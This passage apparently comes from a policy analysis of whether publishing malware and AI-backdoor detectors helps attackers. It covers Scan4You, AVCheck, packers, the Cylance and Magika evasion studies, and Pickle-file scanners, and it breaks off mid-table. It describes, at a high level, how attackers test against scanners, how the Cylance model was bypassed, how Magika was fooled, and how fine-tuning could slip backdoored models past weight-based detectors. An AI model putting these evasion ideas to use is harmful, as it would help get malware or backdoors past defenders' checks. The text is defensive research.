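Retrohunt's limits can help a patient attacker. It searches files uploaded in the past 12 months for customers with the more expensive subscription, and in the past three months for others. Anubis received its first sample of Regin 44 months before the public heard of the malware. If that sample had been uploaded to VirusTotal on the same day, a Retrohunt search made when Regin became public would have missed it. Each search also returns at most 10,000 matches and ignores files larger than 100 megabytes. Most language models are far larger than that,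 so Retrohunt would skip them even though VirusTotal now scans AI model files.

### Scan4You

An attacker who wants to test malware against antivirus products without giving the products' makers a sample needs a collection of products that don't report back. Several criminal businesses, which investigators call counter antivirus services, offered access to such collections.

Scan4You, which started in 2009, became one of the largest of these services. Customers could test a file against more than 35 antivirus engines. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* lists the prices as 15 cents for one scan or $30 a month for up to 100,000. On its website, Scan4You promised customers anonymity and said it would send no reports to the antivirus developers. It also had an API, which smaller services used to resell its scans under their own names.

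In May 2018 a federal jury in Virginia convicted Ruslans Bondars, who had run Scan4You from Latvia, on two counts of conspiracy and one of computer intrusion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cyber-Criminal Residing in Latvia Convicted*). A judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison later that year. The department's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, which takes its figures from trial testimony and court documents, reports that Scan4You had at least thousands of users at its height. One of them tested malware that was later used to steal about 40 million credit and debit card numbers from shops across the United States, and the intrusion cost one retailer about $292 million. Another developed Citadel, a malware kit that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. The developer built Scan4You's checks into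 Citadel so that its users could scan their malware without visiting the website.

For sentencing, the court held Bondars responsible for $20.5 billion in losses, but that figure doesn't measure how much the testing added to the damage. Some of the malware would have succeeded without it, and some of the developers would have found another way to test. Still, thousands of people paid for the scan results, including some who ran very large frauds, so they must have thought the results were worth having.

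According to the Department of Justice, legitimate scanning services share data about uploaded files with antivirus companies and tell their users that they do, whereas Scan4You promised its users not to share it.

Scan4You didn't entirely keep its promise, because it also let customers check whether security companies had blocked a web address, and its operators set this up so that every such request went to Trend Micro's servers. Trend Micro noticed in 2012, when someone in Latvia kept checking malicious addresses minutes before criminals began to use them. It logged the requests for years and passed information to the FBI from 2014. According to *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, details of scanned files also leaked for limited periods. Trend Micro's *Operators of Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Convicted* reports that the company could often block a malicious address before the attack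 began. As far as Trend Micro knows, Scan4You never warned its customers.

The business was also modest. Trend Micro estimates that it earned about $15,000 a month in 2013 and perhaps two or three times as much later. The operators had to maintain around 40 antivirus products on many virtual machines and stop the products from reporting what they scanned. A few experienced groups ran their own checkers so they wouldn't have to trust another criminal. Rove Digital, an Estonian group that made money from fraudulent ad clicks, had its own by 2009.

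Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after the arrests of Bondars and a second administrator, Jurijs Martisevs. Trend Micro expected customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the main surviving competitor, but saw no significant growth there in May or June. It concluded that most of Scan4You's users had stopped using such services.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Trend Micro could see only checks of web addresses, and only from services that sent them to its servers. A customer who moved to a better-run service, or who bought a few scanners and tested at home, would have looked the same as one who gave up. The company had also helped the FBI close Scan4You and had an interest in the operation's success.

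### AVCheck

Counter antivirus services were still operating eight years later. On 27 May 2025, authorities in the United States, the Netherlands and Finland took AVCheck offline, along with several related sites that sold crypting, which uses software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. Customers could disguise a program with a crypting service, then use AVCheck to test whether antivirus programs still detected it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* puts the total at four domains and their server.

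The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes AVCheck as one of the largest services of its kind in the world. Its website offered to scan files with 26 antivirus engines (The Hacker News, 2025). Court documents quoted in The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* link one of the crypting sites to Ryuk, a ransomware group, and to at least 37 other investigations across 29 FBI field offices. The authorities haven't published a comparable count for AVCheck.

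The seizure was one of four major actions against malware operations in about a week, according to CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025). Dutch police had also set up a fake login page to confront AVCheck's users and warn them off. They said the investigation had produced key evidence about the service's administrators and users. As with Scan4You, customers who had paid for secrecy exposed themselves to investigators by using the service.

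AVCheck's verdicts may not have been very reliable either. According to The Hacker News, the Canadian security company eSentire analyzed a crypting product that its sellers advertised as "fully undetected" based on AVCheck's results. Several security products on VirusTotal detected it. One likely reason is that VirusTotal runs many more engines. Antivirus companies may also have learned from the copies that reached VirusTotal, while they got no information from AVCheck's clean results.

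After the seizure, eSentire saw criminals move to other scanning services with "no distribution" policies, and named five. This contradicts what Trend Micro reported in 2017. The accounts may differ because customers had several alternatives by 2025, or because the two companies could observe different things. Either way, closing one service didn't keep private scan results off the market for long.

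### Whether VirusTotal helped attackers or exposed them

One could conclude from this history that attackers learned from VirusTotal how to get past antivirus software. It gave them free verdicts from dozens of products at once, and Dixon watched the number of products that flagged their malware fall as they used it.

But copycats were already testing commercial scanners themselves, as Filiol had reported in 2006, so VirusTotal didn't create the opportunity. Scan4You's operators needed only copies of the scanners to build their service. If Google had closed VirusTotal in 2012, testing would have become less convenient for amateurs, but organised groups would have carried on much as before.

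On the other reading, VirusTotal exposed careless attackers and drove careful ones to services that charged for secrecy. Scan4You is the best evidence for this. Its customers paid for scans that VirusTotal offered free, and it had about half as many engines as VirusTotal has today. Its main attraction was its promise not to share what they submitted, so they evidently saw sharing as a danger.

This probably gave the public little protection, because attackers could avoid VirusTotal for 15 cents a scan, which wouldn't deter anyone planning a serious fraud. The bigger drawback for them was having to trust a criminal business that might leak or fall into the hands of the police, and investigators did eventually get useful evidence from both Scan4You and AVCheck. But the evidence took years to lead to arrests. Trend Micro was logging Scan4You's requests for almost five years before the service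 closed, and by the time of the Citadel and retail losses, the attackers already had the scan results they had paid for.

Sharing therefore probably protected people more from unskilled attackers than from organised ones. How much it helped depended on whether anyone examined the samples. Dixon, like Graziano and colleagues, found attackers whose files had been available to defenders for months, and in most cases nobody had acted on them.

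A downloadable backdoor detector lacks even this limited protection, because its makers never receive an attacker's failed attempts and so can't use them to improve it. A hosted detector could work more like VirusTotal, keeping every submitted model and rechecking it whenever the detector improves, with or without a query limit. But if the operator also offered a private mode with full verdicts for companies that won't share their models, attackers would use it too.

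The evidence for both readings comes almost entirely from attackers who left traces. Dixon could follow a group only if its uploads formed a pattern he could recognise. Graziano and colleagues could find only developers who submitted at least two similar versions of their code within a week and hadn't compressed or encrypted it. Trend Micro saw Scan4You's customers because of the way its operators had set up the checks. An attacker who tests on a disconnected computer appears in none of these studies, so nobody knows whether the people who tested in public were most malware developers or a small, unusually careless minority. It is also hard to judge what Dixon's disclosure achieved, because any decline in suspicious uploads to VirusTotal after 2014 would look the same whether attackers had stopped testing or had started paying for Scan4You.

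## Packers and the cost of hiding malware

An attacker who learns from VirusTotal or Scan4You that scanners detect a program has to change the program without breaking it, which the Comment Crew didn't always manage. A packer makes this much easier by compressing or encrypting the finished program and adding a short routine that restores the original code in memory when the file runs. The program behaves as before, but the stored file looks different, so a signature taken from the original no longer matches it.

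Repacking a program with a different packer produces another unfamiliar file. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports that VirusTotal was analysing over 680,000 new samples a day on average, some of which were just repacked copies of known malware. The crypting sites that police seized along with AVCheck sold criminals a service similar to repacking.

Honest developers use packers too. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* that packing began as a way to save disk space. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) adds that companies pack software to stop competitors from studying it and to delay pirated versions. A scanner that flags every packed file will therefore block a lot of legitimate software.

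### From packer signatures to custom packers

Defenders first treated packers like viruses and wrote signatures for them. A packer often adds much the same restoring routine to every file it produces, so a tool such as PEiD can recognise the packer even when it can't read the program inside. But this works only if someone has already studied the packer, and Aghakhani and colleagues cite a finding that PEiD missed about 30 percent of packed files.

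Some antivirus companies blocked files simply because of the packer. One of them, VirusBuster, explained in Virus Bulletin's *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) that it did so because packing was a good sign of malware, it felt it had to block it, and other vendors already did. When a customer brought in a computer that might be infected, VirusBuster's support staff first looked for packed files in the Windows system folders. Any they found were almost certain to be malware.

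Other defenders wrote unpackers, which recover the original program so that a scanner can search it. An unpacker made for one packer may fail on that packer's next version. From about 2006, researchers built more general tools that run the file in a controlled environment and copy its memory after it starts running new code it has written there. Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues (2015), in *SoK*, report that nearly all antivirus products had adopted some form of this method. Running a file this way takes far more time than searching a stored one, and the tool has to determine when the whole program is in memory.

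Many malware authors then wrote their own packers, for which no signature or dedicated unpacker existed. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues cite reports from 2008 and 2010 that 35 percent of packed malware used custom packers.

Tools often fail to identify even well-known packers. Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, tested 17 tools and checked the results by trying to unpack each file. On average, tools that identify the specific packer were right for 44.8 percent of packed files, and tools that only detect whether a file is packed recognised 63.6 percent. For one file packed with Themida, two tools identified the packer as UPX, one as ASPack and two as tElock, while another detected no packing.

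Zhong and colleagues then repaired the tools by pooling their signatures and adding detection rules from publicly available unpackers. This roughly doubled the share of packers the tools named correctly and raised recognition of packed files to at least 99 percent. Advocates of publication expect this kind of benefit, because the repairs used rules from other people's published code. But the errors, like those in the public YARA rules, had lasted until somebody looked for them.

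### How common packing is

Estimates of how much malware is packed depend heavily on how researchers look for packing.

- In 2012, the antivirus researchers Muttik and Kennedy, in *IEEE Software Taggant System in Action*, put the share at 50 percent or more.
- Rahbarinia and colleagues studied three million web downloads over seven months in 2014. Aghakhani and colleagues report their finding that 58 percent of the malicious files and 54 percent of the benign ones used known packers. More than half of the 69 packers appeared in both groups.
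- In a security company's data from 2015 to 2018, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75 percent of malicious samples and, at its highest, 50 percent of benign ones. They consider these minimum figures.

Tools that identify packers by signature give much lower numbers. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues report that one such tool recognised a known packer in 18 percent of the files submitted to the Anubis sandbox in 2011 and in 1 percent in 2013. Packing is unlikely to have fallen that much in two years, and the researchers suggest that the tool's database was out of date or that malware authors had moved to custom packers.

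Many tools detect packing by looking for data that seems random, since compression and encryption both produce it. Mantovani and colleagues collected 50,000 malware samples from 2013 to 2019 that this test would classify as unpacked, and found that over 30 percent were packed.

More recent measurements are scarcer. In *File Packing from the Malware Perspective*, Muralidharan, Cohen and colleagues examined 24,000 malicious and benign files from a ten-year period and concluded that malware authors still used packing widely.

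### How much effort attackers put into packing

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues tested whether packers had become steadily more complex, as one might expect if defenders kept improving their unpackers. They ran packed files on virtual machines for up to 30 minutes each, recorded how the original program reappeared in memory, and sorted the packers into six types by how hard it is to recover the program.

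One collection held 685 samples made with 389 off-the-shelf packers. The other held 7,729 malware files that looked packed but matched no known packer, all submitted to Anubis between mid-2007 and mid-2014. Of these, 6,088 unpacked themselves during the test.

| Type | How the original program reappears | Off-the-shelf packers | Custom packers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One routine restores all of it | 25.3% | 7.3% |
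| II | Several routines run in sequence | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Several routines run in loops | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | Some packer code keeps running alongside the restored program | 12.6% | 13.8% |
| V | The program appears piece by piece | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | Only one piece is readable at a time | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Custom packers were less likely than off-the-shelf ones to be very simple, but also less likely to be of the most complex type. In 99 percent of the custom samples (types I to IV), the whole original program was in memory at some point, so a scanner run at the right moment could have read it. Finding that moment was harder, because in 14 percent of the samples the original program wasn't in the last layer of code to be unpacked, where a simple tool would search for it.

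The mix of packer types hardly changed in seven years, and malware authors mostly didn't use the more complex packers available to them. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues suggest that an average type III packer may already have been enough against automated scanners, while types V and VI take more work to write and slow the malware down. If so, attackers put only as much effort into hiding malware as they needed to evade the scanners.

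The researchers counted a packer as custom if three signature tools failed to recognise it, but the errors that Zhong and colleagues found suggest that some of these packers were ordinary ones the tools had missed.

This history shows that checking whether a program passes a detector is a separate task from making a version that passes and still works, though the argument about publication tends to conflate them. Publishing a detector makes checking easier for an attacker. It does little to change how hard it is to make a working version that passes, and packers had already made that easy.

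### Whether classifiers learned malice or packing

By the late 2010s, several security companies were selling scanners that used machine learning to judge a file without running it. The companies reported good detection rates even on packed malware, which was surprising because packing is supposed to hide the program. Many experts suspected that the scanners had only learned to recognise packing.

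Aghakhani and colleagues tested this. They took Windows programs from a security company and from EMBER, a public collection, and discarded 4,113 whose sources disagreed on whether they were malicious. They then inspected 20 malicious files that their tools had labeled unpacked and found that 18 were packed, so they dropped all the malicious files with that label. The final set held 4,396 unpacked benign programs, 12,647 packed benign ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. The researchers ran all of these through nine common packers and one of their own, which added 341,444 files whose packer they knew for certain.

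Their first classifier was trained on unpacked benign programs and packed malware, an imbalance common in such data. It wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of unpacked benign programs as malware, but 23.4 percent of packed ones. They then trained classifiers on benign programs from four packers and malware from five others, and tested them on programs with the two groups of packers swapped. Accuracy fell to between 0.01 and 12.57 percent, far worse than guessing, because the classifiers had learned which packers went with malware and ignored the programs inside.

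The classifier did better when the benign and malicious programs in its training data came evenly from the same packers, with a false positive rate of about 12 percent and about 11 percent of malware missed. Packers evidently leave some traces of the original program, though the traces don't necessarily reveal what the program does.

The improvement often didn't carry over to packers missing from the training data. When the researchers left out one packer at a time, the false positive rate on that packer's files ranged from 5 percent for Petite to 83 percent for kkrunchy. A classifier trained on all nine packers missed 42 percent of the packed malware collected from real use. This is a serious weakness because attackers can write their own packers.

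In February 2019 the researchers submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files from each packer to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six commercial machine-learning engines. Across the nine common packers, the engines wrongly flagged between 67 and 92 percent of the benign files. One engine flagged 81.8 percent of the benign files packed with PECompact and 81.6 percent of the malicious ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups. The researchers also used Themida, a commercial packer, to pack 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, and more than ten engines flagged 564 of them.

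VirusTotal discourages using its results to compare products, and Aghakhani and colleagues did not rank the engines. Still, the errors were too large and too consistent to blame on one poor product. Researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label training data for new classifiers, so packed benign programs may be mislabeled as malware in that data. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) reports that packing is still far more common among the malicious samples in training collections than among the benign ones.

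The six engines were closed products, but secrecy had not prevented the mistake. Outsiders could measure it only because VirusTotal let them submit files and read the verdicts, and attackers want the same access. Aghakhani and colleagues published their code and all 392,168 files so that others could check for the same fault. Of the 30 earlier papers they reviewed, ten didn't mention packing or similar disguises, and researchers had not published the data for most related work.

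### The Taggant System

Antivirus and packer companies also tried to make packer users accountable. Their scheme, the Taggant System, came from a security group at the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards. A taggant is a marker that manufacturers add to explosives so that investigators can trace them. In *IEEE Software Taggant System*, Kennedy and Muttik proposed a digital equivalent that would show which packer licence was used to create a file.

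Muttik and Kennedy's 2012 slides describe a system for tracing packed malware to the copy of the packer that produced it. The IEEE verified a packer company, and each customer's copy of the packer received its own cryptographic certificate. Each file the packer produced carried a marker containing the certificate, the time, and hashes that would reveal later changes. If analysts found malware with a valid marker, they could blacklist the certificate, and antivirus products could block everything from that copy of the packer. Knowing how the system worked would not let an attacker forge another customer's marker.

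Fourteen security companies and ten packer companies backed the project. Security companies paid $8,000 a year for access to the blacklist, while packer companies got 500 certificates free and paid about 33 cents for each one after that. Honest packer users could expect fewer false alarms. Muttik and Kennedy hoped to solve the packed malware problem in two to three years.

Progress was slower than that. Virus Bulletin's *IEEE announces Anti-Malware Support Service* (2014) reported the launch of a service that combined the markers with an exchange of information about clean files. Kennedy (2016), in *IEEE Anti-Malware Support Service Goes Live*, wrote that both parts had begun operating only in late 2015. He named Microsoft as a subscriber and described a second version of the marker for other types of file. In an October 2016 talk titled *IEEE Anti-Malware Support Service*, Kennedy presented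 the work mainly as a way to reduce false positives, a much smaller aim than ridding the internet of packed malware.

There are no public figures on how many files carried the marker or how many licences the IEEE blacklisted, and it is unclear how long the service lasted. The service did not stop malware authors from using packers, since three quarters of the malware in Aghakhani and colleagues' data, which runs to the end of 2018, was packed.

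The most likely reason is that the system could only reach people who used a participating packer. A speaker at the 2010 Virus Bulletin conference had already pointed out that it would need packer companies, developers of free packers and the public to cooperate. The project did produce a version of UPX, a free packer, that added markers, but nobody had to use it. UPX accounted for 55 percent of the 2012 Anubis files that the signature tool matched to a known packer. People who wrote custom packers had no licence to lose. A missing marker would have been suspicious only if nearly all honest packed software carried one.

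### How far the comparison with AI models goes

People who share AI models also change them for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, merging combines the weights of several models, and quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. All three alter the weights of a clean model, much as packing alters the bytes of a clean program.

A backdoor detector that analyses weights could therefore repeat the mistake Aghakhani and colleagues found. If most of its clean training examples are original models and most of its backdoored ones are fine-tuned, it may learn to recognise fine-tuning. It would score well on a test with the same imbalance, then flag clean fine-tuned models. A fair test needs clean models that have been changed in the same ways as the backdoored ones. If the detector is public, anyone who fine-tunes models can run that test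 on their own work. Otherwise, they may not learn of the problem until a customer's scanner rejects their model.

The comparison with packers does not extend to recovering the original. A packed program contains the original code and has to restore it to run, which is why unpackers work. A fine-tuned model holds no intact copy of the earlier model, so there is nothing to unpack. Running the model doesn't help much either, unless the tester knows the trigger.

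Altering a model is also riskier for the attacker than packing a program. Packing is designed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Aghakhani and colleagues checked their packed files and found that 94.6 percent still behaved like the originals. Fine-tuning and merging change the weights that produce the behaviour, so they may weaken the backdoor. The attacker therefore has to test each new version. Quantising a model is usually cheap, but fine-tuning a large one can be expensive. Trigger inversion, which searches for the behaviour itself, may still find a backdoor that survives these changes.

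Attackers would also be harder to hold accountable. Much of the software for fine-tuning and merging models is free and open, so there is no licence to revoke. A site that hosts models could ban the account that uploaded a backdoored one, but that would not remove copies on other sites, and the attacker could open another account.

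## Cylance and Magika, a secret malware model and a public one

Aghakhani and colleagues saw only the verdicts of the commercial scanners they tested through VirusTotal, but someone who installs such a scanner often gets the trained model as well. In 2019 two researchers in Sydney studied a copy of Cylance's scanner and found a way to get most malware past it. Cylance had kept its model secret, but in 2024 Google published Magika, a model that helps decide how Gmail checks attachments. Google researchers later measured how easily an attacker could fool it.

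### Cylance's secret model

CylancePROTECT gives each program file a score between -1,000, the most malicious, and 1,000. It measures thousands of the file's features, such as size and structure, and a neural network turns them into the score. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance trained the network on about a billion malicious and benign files and retrained it only about every six months. Cylance's selling point was that a model trained on known malware could recognise malware that nobody had written yet. BlackBerry bought the company for $1.4 billion.

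Cylance made its product's code hard to read and encrypted the model. It also restricted independent testing. In SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry*, a competitor complains that Cylance refused comparative tests unless the testers used its methods. Cylance said that most independent tests favoured companies with signature databases, and it gave prospective customers malware samples for their own tests. In one of these tests, its product flagged all 48 samples, but seven turned out to be harmless.

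Encryption couldn't keep the model from customers for long, because a customer's computer has to decrypt the model to run the scanner and so holds everything needed to read it. People have extracted perceptual hashes, which are systems for recognising known images, from devices in much the same way. The Sydney researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber, found further clues in patent filings and public talks. They described themselves as "not AI experts", but the analysis, the technique and the write-up took about a week in total, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

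Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the technique worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on up to 88.54 percent of another 384 malicious files. Vice reported about 84 percent for the larger group. The researchers also ran modified malware on a computer protected by the product, and the product didn't stop it.

The technique succeeded 50 percent of the time in BlackBerry's internal tests, according to a vulnerability note from CERT/CC (2019), a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. CERT/CC doesn't explain the gap between the two results, but judges that an attacker would need little effort either way. BlackBerry also rejected Skylight's description of the technique as "universal", because it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components and only in certain circumstances.

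### How quickly BlackBerry fixed it

Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first, but withheld some details an attacker would have needed. Security researchers usually prefer coordinated disclosure, which means telling a tool's maker about a flaw privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. Ashkenazy said he and Zini didn't consider the technique a software vulnerability and were targeting the idea of relying on AI alone. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the way they published "completely irresponsible".

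Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) announced that it had fixed the file scoring that runs on its own servers and would update customers' computers within days. The company had added checks for tampering and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Ashkenazy had expected a proper repair to take much longer, because the company would have to retrain the model without bringing back the false alarms it had worked to remove.

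BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a testing company, to check the repair. SE Labs modified several kinds of common malware, using Skylight's technique and others. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), published on 6 September, reports that the updated product caught every variation. The announcement doesn't give the number of variations.

The next day, seven weeks after the original disclosure, Skylight reported that its technique still worked on the home edition. It also published the details it had held back. Skylight could not check the enterprise edition, which SE Labs had tested.

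CERT/CC accepted that the patch should stop Skylight's technique and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the features still in the model would "almost certainly" let attackers evade it, and it advised customers to add other layers of protection. It is unclear whether criminals had found the weakness before Skylight did, or how many used it afterwards.

### Magika and Gmail

Magika identifies a file's type, such as PDF, spreadsheet or JavaScript, but doesn't judge whether the file is malicious. Gmail needs the file type to choose a scanner, because its best malware scanners each specialise in one type and are too slow to run on every attachment. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, Gmail may send it to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs.

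Google trained the first version of Magika on 24 million files of 113 types (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024). It correctly identified the type of about 99 percent of test files, and its weights needed only a megabyte of memory. In Gmail, it sent Microsoft Office document scanners several million files a day that the older methods would have missed.

Google published the model and a program for running it in February 2024. Outsiders soon sent more than 100 problem reports and proposed changes, and VirusTotal began running Magika on every file it received. When Google published *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), people were downloading Magika more than a million times a month, and it recognised over 200 file types.

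Magika's developers, Fratantonio and colleagues, warned that attackers could use the open model to work out how to make it misidentify a file, and that making it resistant to such attacks would take significant work. Gmail used Magika anyway, alongside older methods of identifying files, because it was more accurate than those methods on many important file types.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested how serious the risk was. When the study began, the public model and the one in Gmail had the same weights, so an attacker could download an exact copy of this part of Gmail's defences.

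The researchers tested seven common file formats and required every altered file to keep working. They fooled Magika 90 percent of the time by changing at most 13 bytes, and every time when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

Those rates are for fooling Magika alone. Gmail has other checks, and the researchers tested the whole system only once, by emailing a malicious PDF to their own account, where it arrived. They had permission from the Gmail team and sent no malware to anyone else. That one delivery proves that the attack was possible, but doesn't establish how often it would have worked. The attack also required changes that might have prevented some recipients from opening the file.

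### What the defence cost

Nasr and colleagues looked for a way to protect Gmail while leaving Magika public. All the defences they tried gave Gmail a private model that differed from the public one.

The simplest defense was to train the same design again from a different random starting point. A basic attack that changed ten bytes worked 35 percent of the time against this private model, compared with 90 percent when the attacker had the exact weights. But an attacker with more computing power could regain most of the lost success rate. Even when the private model was changed to read different parts of a file, a well-resourced attacker still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

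The researchers also trained the private model on altered files to make it resist such changes. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99 to 97 percent when they trained it on changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90 percent with changes of up to 15. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model had been trained on still evaded detection.

The researchers chose a defence that uses a secret key to lightly scramble a file's bytes before the private model processes them. An attacker who had the public model and a lot of computing power, and who knew about the defence but lacked the key, succeeded only 20 percent of the time even when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. It lowers accuracy slightly, and heavier scrambling would lower it much more. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail, and the researchers report that none of the attacks in their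 paper still work there.

An attacker could exceed the 20 percent figure. The researchers counted altered bytes to compare defences, and they acknowledge that a real attacker has no particular reason to stop at 50. They also found that an attacker who tested files directly against the private model could do better than one who relied on the public copy. Anyone can run such tests by opening a Gmail account and sending files to it, though Google can watch for suspicious activity.

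### Secret models on customers' computers

The success rates in the two cases look similar, but they can't support the simple conclusion that secrecy failed and openness worked. Skylight measured how often malware got past a complete product, while Nasr and colleagues measured how often one component misidentified a file.

Outsiders also found and reported Cylance's weakness even though the company had published nothing, and BlackBerry released a fix within days. Advocates of publication expect it to bring these same benefits. Secrecy may have delayed the discovery, since Skylight had to take the product apart before it could test its ideas. But the whole project took a week, so the delay was probably short once someone competent started looking.

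Restricting who could get the product may have been more effective than hiding how it worked. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini had also tried to get a scanner from CrowdStrike, a competitor, but that it was harder to obtain. They chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. A criminal planning to attack a company protected by CrowdStrike would have more reason to keep trying than the researchers did.

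The most important difference between the cases may be where the secret part runs. Gmail's private model and key stay on Google's servers, and an attacker sees only what happens to the messages. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle fairly closely, since Google has published the design of the defence and can replace the key if it leaks. Cylance couldn't have protected its product this way, because any key would have been on the customer's computer along with the model. A downloadable backdoor detector would have the same problem, whether or not its makers published the code.

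The 35 percent result is a rare measurement of what an attacker gains from having a detector's exact weights instead of only its design. Leibowicz and colleagues had argued that a rebuilt detector would be an imperfect copy, and in this experiment it was. A group could therefore hinder attackers with few resources by publishing its method and withholding the trained model. This would do much less against attackers who can afford to train many models. It is also unclear whether the figure would be similar for backdoor detectors, which examine whole models instead of a small part of a file.

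### Whether Google needed to publish Magika

Nasr and colleagues argue that publishing Magika made attacks easier but also let security researchers study a real system and develop better defences. Their study is weak evidence that publication helped defenders. All ten authors did the work at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and seven had co-written the original Magika paper, so the team could have run the same tests even if Google had kept the model secret.

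However, Google might not have done so. The model was worth testing thoroughly because it processes hundreds of billions of files a week and an identical copy was public, and the developers had publicly invited others to try to fool it. Outsiders took part, including one who reported a deceptive file on the project's public bug tracker, which the developers found that a newer version identified correctly. If the model had been secret, outsiders wouldn't have received that invitation or sent those reports, though attackers also wouldn't have had a perfect copy to practise on. Much of the danger that Google fixed existed because it had used the same weights in public and in Gmail.

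The repair also depended on unusual resources. Google had specialists in attacks on AI models, engineers who could change Gmail, and a large private collection of training files. Computing power was a smaller obstacle, since Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original model in about a week on a machine with one graphics card. A university group could afford such a machine, but it may have nobody to maintain the detector after the paper is finished.

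Google still keeps Gmail's current weights, its key and the training data secret. The researchers withheld their attack code from the public, although universities can ask for it. They published the code for the defence and promised guidance on collecting similar training data.

Other organisations that use the public Magika model don't get Gmail's protection, because attackers can download the same weights. To get the same protection, they would have to collect millions of files, train a private version with their own key, and keep it on computers that attackers can't reach.

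## Scanners for malicious model files and the disclosure of their flaws

Google could repair Gmail's defences in private because it ran them on its own servers. But anyone can download, read and run PickleScan, the free tool Hugging Face uses to look for malicious code in model files. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders repeatedly found flaws in PickleScan. Most reported the flaws to its maintainer before publishing them, so there is a dated public record of how well private reporting worked.

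### How a Pickle file runs code

Most of the instructions in a Pickle file only create numbers, text or lists, but a few import a function and call it with inputs the file supplies. A legitimate model file uses these to reassemble the model's layers. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a file cannot contain functions, only refer to ones on the user's computer. This gives little protection, because Python includes functions that run any text as a program. A malicious file can call one of them to run the attacker's commands while the model is loading, before the user types a prompt.

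*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that security researchers have warned about the risks of pickle files since 2011. Pickle has remained in use because it is convenient and PyTorch, the main software library for building models, uses it by default.

### Forbidden and permitted functions

A scanner can read a file's instructions without running them and list the functions the file would import. It then has to determine which are dangerous. ModelScan relies mainly on a list of forbidden functions, while Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, relies mainly on a list of permitted ones. PickleScan uses both.

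A scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function the list omits. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls a complete list impossible in practice, because it would have to name every dangerous function in nearly every Python library. The company therefore examined 3,000 files from the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, found that most used the same few functions, and made a list of the harmless ones to permit. In its own test, the new list stopped every malicious file and passed 99 percent of clean ones. The company made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean ones, so the test didn't include attacks designed to evade the list.

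An attacker can use a published list of forbidden functions to see what its authors thought of, and so what they may have missed. A list of permitted functions reveals only what its authors consider useless for an attack, so if they are right, publishing it does almost no harm.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) warns that strict permitted lists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the check off. JFrog, a security company that sells model scanning, prefers a forbidden list maintained by a research team. Fickling kept a forbidden list alongside its permitted one, but the forbidden list had a gap. In December 2025 the vulnerability database GCVE recorded that earlier versions of Fickling had rated some unsafe files as likely safe.

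### Scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. If a scanner finds a file unsafe, visitors see a warning. For Pickle files, the site also lists the imported functions and highlights any that look suspicious. The company describes this as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

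Several other scanners now check the same files, including ClamAV, which Cisco has updated to recognise risks in Pickle files, and one from the security company Protect AI. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

In October 2025 VirusTotal joined the scanners that check files on Hugging Face. Its verdict appears on a file's page, with a link to the full report, so people can read it before they download the file. VirusTotal also said it was adding PickleScan and ModelScan to its own scanners.

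This helps careful users, but the uploader can read the scanners' verdicts too. For research, Trail of Bits put a harmful Pickle file in a test repository on Hugging Face, saw that no scanner flagged it, and published the result without naming the function involved. An attacker could do the same but would leave a copy of the file on Hugging Face's servers, much as with VirusTotal, while running PickleScan or ModelScan locally would avoid this.

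### False alarms

Qin and colleagues compared their own scanner, DITTO, with the three open tools on 959 clean and 92 malicious Pickle models. Each tool's error rates below cover only the models it scanned successfully.

| Scanner | Models it could scan | Clean models wrongly flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
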